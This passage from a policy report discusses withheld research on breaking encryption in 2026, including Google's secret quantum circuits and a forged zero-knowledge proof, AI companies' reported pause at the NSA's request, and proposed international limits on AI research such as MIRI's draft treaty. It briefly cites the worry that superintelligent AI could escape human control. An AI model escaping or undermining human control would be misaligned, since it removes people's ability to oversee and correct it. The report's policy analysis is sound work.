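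Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to report, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports and said it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts. Such disclosure is useful because readers who know about a large cut can ask an independent body to review the full version.

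Open weights let safety researchers look inside a Chinese model, retrain it and publish everything they find without asking the developer. But they can't assume that Claude or GPT-6 would behave in the same way. Without information about the training data, they also often can't tell why the model behaves as it does. Safety researchers outside the companies can use the most capable models only as customers, which puts them in a similar position to the biochemists of 1914, who lost access to the foreign work they most relied on.

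## Withheld attacks on encryption in 2026

In 2026 companies began withholding research on breaking encryption, this time for security rather than commercial reasons. In March, Google announced a way for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption with fewer computing resources than earlier methods, but kept the method secret. Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased AI models to find weaknesses in encryption in use today, and reported them privately to the US government. By December, according to press reports, the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the companies to pause such research and was considering rules for it.

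### Google's secret circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, electronic passports, private messages and most cryptocurrencies. Each user has a private key, which is a very large secret number, and a public key calculated from it. The calculation is quick, but no ordinary computer can feasibly reverse it. A large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994.

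Nobody has built a quantum computer capable of these attacks, so researchers estimate how large it would have to be. They count logical qubits, which are units of memory protected against errors, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two circuits, or sequences of quantum operations, for breaking the 256-bit keys that Bitcoin uses.

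| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,200 | 90 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,450 | 70 million |
| Earlier record for fewest qubits | 1,100 | More than 100 billion |
| Earlier record for fewest gates | More than 2,200 | About 200 million |

Google's circuits were about ten times as efficient as the best earlier ones in their combined use of qubits and gates. The company estimated that they would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the error-prone hardware from which engineers build logical qubits. An earlier estimate, for a different type of machine, was about 9 million. A fast quantum computer that had done part of the work in advance could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to redirect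 a payment before it was recorded.

Google had previously published such circuits in full, including in its work on breaking RSA, another common type of encryption. Babbush and colleagues argued that the risk of misuse had grown too great to continue doing so. They still wanted to publish the estimates, because people who underestimate how close an attack is will delay replacing vulnerable systems. They compared their approach to the embargo that researchers observe while a company repairs a software flaw. But they worried that a claim without evidence would look like an attempt to frighten cryptocurrency owners. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that the company consulted the US government.

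### How the proof worked

Google's solution was a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has a secret with a particular property without revealing the secret. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the American computer security company Trail of Bits, gives a simple example. Someone feeds two secret numbers into a program that adds them, and publishes a proof that the program ran correctly and produced 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

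In Google's case, the secret input was a circuit for the most computationally demanding step of the attack, which the full attack repeats 28 times. A public program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stopped if any answer was wrong, and counted the qubits and gates. The program generated the inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply pick inputs that suited it. A circuit that gave a wrong answer for one input in a thousand would have a 0.999^9,024 chance of passing every test, or about 1 in 8,300. Passing the tests was strong enough evidence because the attack can tolerate a few wrong answers.

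The proof covered one circuit with 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and another with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million. Some news reports gave these as the figures for the whole attack, which makes it appear to need less than a thirtieth of the gates Google claimed.

### A forged proof

On 17 April, about two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat Google's. Google's verification software accepted it as showing that Trail of Bits had a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which is impossible.

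The company had found mistakes in the program that checked the circuit, but had made no advance in quantum computing. The program performed operations with invalid labels but did not count them, so the total omitted about 6 million Toffoli gates. It also allowed operations that erase information, which a quantum circuit of this kind can't do. Google corrected the program, and the flaw did not affect Google's scientific claims.

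Until the correction, however, a reader could not tell a genuine proof from a forged one. Specialists can check a published circuit directly, but they can trust a zero-knowledge proof only if the software behind it is sound. Anyone who believed Google in early April was therefore relying partly on its reputation, which the proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How long the secret lasted

In the *Scientific American* article *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, Bischoff says the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, which seems too short. Researchers in China posted a related design, with code, within days of Google's announcement. But Gidney, the Google researcher who designed the secret circuits, credits André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria with matching them first, about two months later.

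Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counts 63 days before Google's secret circuits were reproduced. Schrottenloher's circuits for the key step used about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and about 11 per cent fewer Toffoli gates. He published both the paper and the code. He had worked out the main idea from Google's earlier papers, and Gidney had known that somebody could do this.

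Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." He thought that announcing a secret solution attracts other researchers to the problem and assures them that they will find something. A hostile government also learns from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. Google could not avoid drawing attention to the problem, because it wanted people to know the estimate.

The two months of secrecy probably added very little security. By July 2026, according to Bischoff, the largest quantum computers had just under 100 logical qubits, less than a tenth of what the attack needs. An attacker who can't build the machine before 2030 loses nothing by waiting until June 2026 to read the design. The secrecy did modest harm, since people planning to replace their encryption could not examine the circuits behind the warning. Ivezic says they can now use the figures with confidence, though he runs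 a consultancy that sells advice on the subject.

A longer embargo would have been hard to design. Trail of Bits notes that security researchers normally wait 30 days after a fix is available before publishing the details of a flaw. Cryptocurrencies have no such date to count from, because their users have to agree on a new system and then move their money to it. Some owners have lost their keys and will never be able to move theirs. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins could be both dormant and vulnerable.

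Justin Drake, who co-wrote Google's paper and works for the Ethereum Foundation in Switzerland, reached the opposite conclusion to Gidney's. realmscape's *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”* quotes his advice to "assume state-of-the-art algorithms will be censored" from then on, either by researchers themselves or under government pressure. He said a blackout in academic publications would be a telling sign.

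### What the AI companies found

The AI companies have disclosed much less about their discoveries than Google did. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't simply repair them. The companies did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

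Much of the rest comes from unnamed sources. The main accounts are Axios's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) and a Reuters report that Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The table separates the claims in these reports from public statements by governments and companies.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
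| From the summer | AI companies tell the government that they are making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption | Unnamed sources (Axios) |
| October | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source (Reuters) |
| November | Google brings its own to a near standstill | Two unnamed sources (Reuters) |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes research on a newer type of encryption | Anthropic |
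| 30 November | The Information reports a pause at OpenAI | Press report |
| 2 December | US agencies announce that AI companies have found weaknesses, and the NSA calls for faster replacement | US government |
| 3 December | *The New York Times* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused at the NSA's request | Press report |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found weaknesses | Both companies |
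| 6 December | Reuters reports the NSA's proposed rules | Two unnamed sources |
| 8 December | The NSA says it is not slowing down technology | NSA |

### The official warning

The NSA issued its statement of 2 December with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say that the official US post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses they found.

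The accompanying guidance tells those operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. It does not say that anyone has broken or weakened these methods. A bank reading it therefore learns that it should replace old encryption soon, but not which of its systems is most at risk.

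The warning still had an effect. The price of bitcoin fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, brought forward their own changes. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their vulnerable encryption by mid-2027, instead of several years from now. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that large American technology companies also supported the government's call. All this happened without anyone publishing an attack, which suggests that a credible warning can be enough to make large companies act.

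By contrast, Anthropic published its other discovery on 30 November, after showing it to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. The research concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards, and described a theoretical attack that would itself need a quantum computer. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, says the attack would need computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use. Publication gave specialists time to check the new standards and gave attackers almost nothing they could use.

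Anthropic had therefore published work on a distant threat and withheld work on a nearer one, which is a sensible distinction. But Reuters' source says the company's cryptography work had been on hold since October. Either Anthropic had finished the lattice research by then or the pause did not cover it.

### The reported pause and the proposed rules

The companies have confirmed on the record that they withheld their findings and restricted access to them, but not that they stopped looking for more. Reuters' two sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. VandeHei also reports a government request, but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

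The sources describe three proposals:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted codebreaking.

The companies already do much of what the last two proposals would require. In their joint statement, they say they reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A compulsory first look would turn this consultation into prepublication review and give researchers less freedom than they had under the voluntary scheme of 1981. The clearance requirement would be the largest change, because it would limit who may do the research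 at all.

The limits on customers could also affect universities. Students of cryptography learn partly by attacking ciphers, and academic researchers test new ciphers the same way. A company that can't tell a student from a thief may refuse both, and the student then has to use a less capable model, perhaps an open one from China.

On 8 December, the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was protecting the companies from foreign spies who were targeting their staff and technology. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA therefore disputed the impression the reports gave without clearly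 denying their main claim.

### Legal authority and scope

Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Governments usually require companies to have clearances for sensitive government work, and have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. It is therefore unclear whether the rules would cover a university mathematician or a small company that uses someone else's AI model.

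The government might try to use some existing powers. It could ask companies to agree to restrictions by contract, which would avoid most legal questions. The Commerce Department could require export licences for sharing results with foreigners, as it did in June for Anthropic's newest models. Patent secrecy orders would not cover research that nobody tries to patent. The 1985 directive that protects fundamental research from restrictions would not apply to work that the companies fund themselves.

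A compulsory rule would probably face a First Amendment challenge, as the encryption export controls of the 1990s did. Those cases concerned people who wanted to publish source code, so they may not settle whether the government can stop a company from using a model to search for weaknesses.

VandeHei reports that the government has already "rejected or pulled back" several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If that is correct, the agency has influenced the companies without a clear legal power to do so. They have strong reasons to cooperate with a government that can restrict their exports. But a company that objects to an informal request has no written decision to challenge, and outsiders can't measure what has been lost because of it.

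### The case for restraint

Replacing encryption takes years, much longer than fixing ordinary software. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June, US agencies have until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. If researchers published a practical attack in 2027, many systems would still be vulnerable.

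Withholding an attack does more to protect short-lived secrets than long-lived ones. Suppose an adversary would learn of an attack in 2028 if researchers published it, and in 2030 if they did not. A card payment made in 2029 would be safe only if the researchers had withheld the attack. A diplomatic message sent in 2027 may have to stay secret for 20 years, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Withholding the attack would protect that message for two more years, but it would still be readable for most of the 20.

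The benefit also depends on how long the secret lasts. Google's lasted 63 days, which is about 4 per cent of the four years until the first American deadline, but about 30 per cent of the time Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves to change their own systems. Secrecy therefore helps organisations that move quickly much more than slow government departments. The AI companies' secret may last longer, because rivals would probably need a similarly capable model or exceptional mathematicians to find the same weaknesses.

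According to VandeHei, intelligence officials also worry that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A company that never does the research has no results to steal. This is the best argument for pausing the work itself, though it becomes weaker if the NSA succeeds in protecting the companies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest in it, and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". A good reason for this view is that the NSA knows more than any company about what foreign intelligence services can already do and which American systems would be hardest to replace.

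However, the NSA also breaks into foreign communications, so if it saw a new weakness first, it could exploit it before anyone else could repair it. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) recalls that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 exposed NSA efforts to weaken encryption, including by influencing an official US standard. The US standards agency later withdrew the algorithm concerned. Another agency, or a panel that included outside cryptographers, could review findings with less of a conflict of interest, although its members would need access to secret information.

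### The case against stopping the research

Shafi Goldwasser, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2012 Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports part of the government's approach. She welcomes closer cooperation between the companies, security agencies and academic cryptographers, and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous findings responsibly. But she opposes slowing down discovery itself, which she distinguishes from caution about publishing a discovery.

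Goldwasser's reason is that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it. If experts stop trying, the cipher will look as safe as before but may not be. She also argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which Fortune disclosed beside her article, but her view is also common among cryptographers with no such commercial interest.

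Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement and said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This was a pointed remark if they had paused such research at the government's request. It suggests that they were more willing to withhold their findings than to stop working.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The Google case gives some support to his view, since a researcher in France matched the secret circuits in two months and researchers in China were working on the same problem. But it is weak evidence that others would rediscover what the AI companies are withholding, because Google's earlier papers contained the main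 idea and the AI companies have not published theirs.

Castro, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, emphasises the harm to defenders, arguing that limiting the search for vulnerabilities could leave consumers, businesses and the US government more exposed. Knowing about a weakness lets defenders replace the affected system first, rather than risk spending years replacing the wrong ones. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts also think such restrictions would harm national security.

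One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The loss is smaller than the roughly two-thirds of the American lead that these figures imply, because the companies kept improving their models in general and stopped only one use of them. When they resume, they will have better models than in October. The more serious danger is that a foreign laboratory with a slightly weaker model keeps searching and finds a weakness that Americans have stopped looking for.

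Withholding the details of a known weakness is therefore much easier to justify than a long halt in research. Withholding keeps a usable attack from criminals who could not have found it themselves, while the people replacing the encryption can still be warned. A halt also keeps defenders from learning about weaknesses. A pause of a few weeks, while the NSA helps the companies secure their systems, would be easier to justify, but neither the agency nor the companies have announced an end date.

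### What allies were told

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, revealed this on 3 December but did not say when the Americans had told the agency. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers, and said that questions about why the details were secret were "for NSA".

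Whitehouse's confirmation is useful because the public has no equivalent of Google's proof. A second government agency has vouched for the finding, although it relied on secret information from the first. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office agreed with the NSA's assessment but said the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organisations should move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said the discovery should end any idea that the deadlines were optional. About 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

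*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the agency had given similar advice about the lattice research, telling organisations to keep to their existing timelines. British experts outside government could judge that advice for themselves because Anthropic had published the research, but they could not do the same for the secret discovery.

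*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Australian agencies joined American and British ones in urging a faster transition. Canadian and German agencies have been less prominent, and it is unclear whether the American government told either country's government about the weaknesses before the public warning. Canada, unlike Germany, belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so it may have received the same classified information as Britain.

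Sharing information secretly in this way leaves a middle power dependent on American decisions. Britain received the information but could not explain it to its companies without American consent. A country outside the alliance may have to plan from the public warning alone, even though its banks and hospitals use the same encryption. Its researchers might spend months looking for the weakness, repeating work that an ally has already done.

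### Foreign cryptographers and security clearances

Cryptography is an international field, and American AI companies employ foreign experts in many countries. If the NSA's rules required American clearances, the companies would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important research for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it.

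A clearance requirement would go further than the deemed export rule, which at least lets a company apply for a licence. It would also make it harder for allies to train their own experts. A Canadian or Dutch cryptographer can now spend two years at an American AI company and bring home experience of the most capable models. Under the requirement, that person might not get the job, or might be unable to use much of what they had learned.

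Some foreign experts would probably do the same research outside the United States, where the NSA would have no right to see it first. Schrottenloher, working at a French public institute, published circuits that matched Google's without needing the US government's permission.

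## Proposed international agreements to limit AI research

The NSA's reported rules would apply to American companies but not to a cryptographer in France. Some AI safety researchers conclude that a serious limit on dangerous research has to be international, and that the United States and China have to agree on it first. These researchers worry more about artificial superintelligence (ASI) than about encryption. ASI means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and they think it could escape human control and cause human extinction. Anyone who accepts even a modest chance of that will tolerate much greater harm to research than this report has described so far.

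The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It contains a full draft agreement with commentary.

### Why a limit on computing may not be enough

Inspectors can find chips more easily than ideas, so an earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), centred on a computing limit. Scher and colleagues would also set a cap, banning any training run of more than 10^24 operations. DeepSeek used about three times that many to train its V3 model. But they argue that a cap would fail on its own, because researchers keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. They cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor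 of three each year, close to Aschenbrenner's figure.

Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 operations to train with today's methods, 100 times the cap. The table shows what happens if efficiency keeps improving at the same rate. The last column uses the draft's figure of about 10^22 operations a week for 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

| Years after the cap | Operations needed | H100 chips needed to finish within a year |
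|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 3,100 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 340 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 110 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 40 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 13 |

By the fifth year, the dangerous model is below the cap. It also fits on a cluster that nobody inspects, because the draft lets people keep up to 16 undeclared H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments could keep lowering both limits, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. If restrictions on research slowed efficiency gains to one doubling every three years, the model would stay above the cap for about 20 years.

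Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Inspectors might get no warning of the next such advance.

The example assumes that research would continue at its old pace under the cap, which is doubtful. In the later paper on verification, Scher cites evidence that several of the most important methods improve small and large training runs by different amounts. Researchers who could not do large runs would struggle to test such methods, so the cap would slow research. But many innovations take only a handful of chips to develop, so much progress would probably continue.

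### The research that MIRI would restrict

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computing needed to get there
- methods for training AI on scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the cap
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
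- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A new technical body would have a Research Controls division, which would classify this work as either controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring, or prohibited. Each member state would send a representative to the division, and researchers could ask it to clarify or change a category. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately move the boundary for 30 days. Longer changes would need approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto.

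The words "significantly" and "dramatically" seem to exempt ordinary improvements, but the commentary in *An International Agreement* says the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. That would include a large share of the papers at any machine learning conference. An earlier version, Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, omitted both words and also covered all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

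The wording matters for papers such as *s1*, which gives a low-compute recipe for training a model to reason. The training took about 0.25% of 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring would begin, so the researchers could have done it without telling anyone. But under the broad reading, the division could prohibit them from publishing the recipe.

### Monitoring papers and people

Member states would have to stop people from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The commentary suggests that governments could start with publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

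Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check compliance, including prepublication review. High-risk organisations and researchers would submit their results to the authorities, who would use AI to speed up the reviews. These organisations and researchers might also have to register their research plans in advance. Computer scientists would have to stop developing high-risk work in public code repositories, where outsiders can follow it from day to day.

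The draft also provides for monitoring people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and each researcher's own government could supervise. The division could track where these researchers worked and place auditors in selected organisations. Each state would need an agency to penalise violations and a secure way for scientists to report restricted discoveries they had made by accident. Scher's list of possible methods includes sting operations and lie detectors, though Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs work for screening.

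Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think an international agreement to limit AI research is feasible because relatively few people do the relevant work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. They cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. Governments set it up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

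The design would also limit training runs above 10^22 operations to techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would read the code before each run. This rule doesn't depend on detecting the research itself. A laboratory that had secretly found a better method could not use it in a large declared data centre without exposing itself, but it could still use the method in a data centre that inspectors did not know about.

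### What would stay legal, and how states would join

Companies could keep running existing models. Researchers could work on drug discovery, materials, climate science and robots for specific tasks, and could train small models without permission. The technical body could also allow larger runs for uses such as self-driving cars. People could keep open-weight models they had already downloaded, because nobody can recall them, but could not train them much further.

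MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a deal between the United States and China that other countries would join later. Only members could buy AI chips and the equipment to make them. Scher and colleagues also mention economic sanctions against reluctant states. Members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. A middle power that refused to join could lose access to most advanced computing.

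A middle power that joined would give up considerable control. A Canadian university that wanted to train a model for more than about a week on 16 H100s would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Canada would have a representative in the Research Controls division, and the council might invite it to discussions, but it would have no vote on the council. Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects who leads in AI, that a small council can act quickly, and that it could later admit states with particular leverage over AI development.

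Some middle powers have such leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. These countries could bargain for a seat on the council before joining. Alex Amadori and colleagues have asked how middle powers might prevent superintelligence. Any such plan would have to influence the United States and China, because a research ban that covered only Canada and the Netherlands would not apply to the leading laboratories.

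The authors admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Guarding against terrorists rather than rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on deterrence between the great powers instead of a ban. They expect that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their plan, states would cooperate mainly to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors.

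They would have governments track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and have companies protect both model weights and research ideas. They want this protection to be strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and disloyal insiders, but consider it implausible to keep secrets from a superpower. Trying would make sabotage more likely, and could take years and drive away foreign talent. They say Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wanted laboratories locked down against Chinese spies.

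Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose a ban on AI research or a general review of papers. They emphasise chips because computing power has a correlation of over 95 per cent with AI models' scores on standard tests. This correlation is weaker support than it sounds, because newer models usually had better methods as well as more computing power, and it can't separate their effects.

The proposed international agreement is stricter about model weights. It would forbid anyone to release the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist, because terrorists could then use the model indefinitely. Legitimate virologists would get access after an identity check.

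By 2026 it was no longer clear where to draw this line. IFP, a Washington think tank, says that current models significantly outperform human virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory work. Anyone can already download gpt-oss-120b, which scored almost as well as OpenAI's best closed model on a similar test. If governments defined the limit by such tests, they might ban something already public. It would be better to define it by whether a model actually helps people make a pathogen, but that is much harder to test safely.

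### A slowdown that requires openness

An international agreement could slow AI without restricting publication. Axios' *First look* describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and AI companies would be open about "everything but the model weights".

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains how publishing AI companies' research could help regulators. Its author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and describes preparing a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI. METR had to justify each question in advance, company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss all the information. If companies published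 their methods, outside scientists could investigate problems that nobody had thought to ask about. Researchers at rival companies could also point out violations of even a loosely worded rule as they happened. The author concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would lose much of its lead.

MIRI would prohibit people from publishing a much more efficient training method, while the AI Futures Project would require them to publish it. The better policy depends largely on how much hardware a dangerous model needs. As long as it needs a large data centre and inspectors are watching those centres, readers can do little harm with a published method, and openness makes the inspectors' work easier. If a modest cluster is enough, publication gives the method to people nobody is monitoring, and governments can't take it back.

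Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of the AI Futures plan, says the plan's authors recognise a version of this risk. If consumer hardware production seemed likely to roughly double, they might limit sales or redesign the chips so that people could not train AI on them. But in the worked example above, the danger grows without any increase in hardware.

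### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within about a day, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

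The signatories were concerned that AI that does AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to manage it. Fortune (2026) quotes their view that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. This is a much smaller request than MIRI's ban because it seeks only the ability to slow down.

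That request does not include limits on publication. IFP, which analysed the letter in August, found the term "pacing" vague enough to cover many policies. It suggested setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and giving companies that cross them incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work or to applications of existing AI. None of IFP's 23 recommendations would stop researchers from publishing papers, and the first is that companies publish more about how far they have automated their research. IFP does want better protection for model weights and action against distillation. Shortly before the letter, Anthropic similarly called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but said it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

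Pacing could still lead to publication limits. If American companies slowed down but kept publishing efficient methods, a competitor outside the agreement could use those methods to overtake the companies. The companies would then have a security argument for withholding methods they already keep secret for commercial reasons.

### How far nuclear secrecy is a guide

MIRI's researchers draw many of their precedents from nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building them secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out without government help. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the courts have never settled whether the doctrine is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

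Nuclear secrecy had a great advantage over AI secrecy because someone who has read a bomb design still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, conspicuous plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. In AI, as Scher points out, only chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips.

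Chips resemble uranium in that only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones, and governments can count them. But better bomb designs can reduce the uranium needed only to a limited extent, whereas in the worked example better methods cut the number of chips needed by a factor of more than 200 in five years. The nuclear comparison therefore supports controls on chips more than controls on papers. MIRI wants controls on both because improvements in AI methods can undo a limit on chips.

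Governments controlled most nuclear weapons research from early on, whereas AI methods are already in textbooks and company files, and tens of thousands of people know them. The draft acknowledges that this makes a ban harder.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. A similar result for AI would not meet MIRI's standard, though most governments would regard it as a success. MIRI's researchers compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a mass nuclear exchange, so they would consider even one failure unacceptable.

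### Whether anyone could enforce a research ban

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Tracking researchers helps only while people are necessary for research. Once AI can do most of the work, a secret project needs little more than chips. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. IFP also reports that Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement on an open problem in AI safety in about a week, against 23 per cent for two human researchers.

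This weakens the original design. In 2025 MIRI's researchers said inspectors could concentrate on training because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. They warned that once models could do so, governments would also have to control how people use them. This could mean scanning users' questions and the models' answers for signs of forbidden research, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

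Scher replies that a ban can work without catching everyone, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Progress might fall less than effort, particularly if the remaining researchers had capable AI to help them.

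The draft also lets members request an inspection of a suspicious site. The executive council would have to approve the request by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. If the council approved, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have never used their right to such inspections, so there is little evidence from that treaty of how well they work.

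### Academic freedom and the power to monitor

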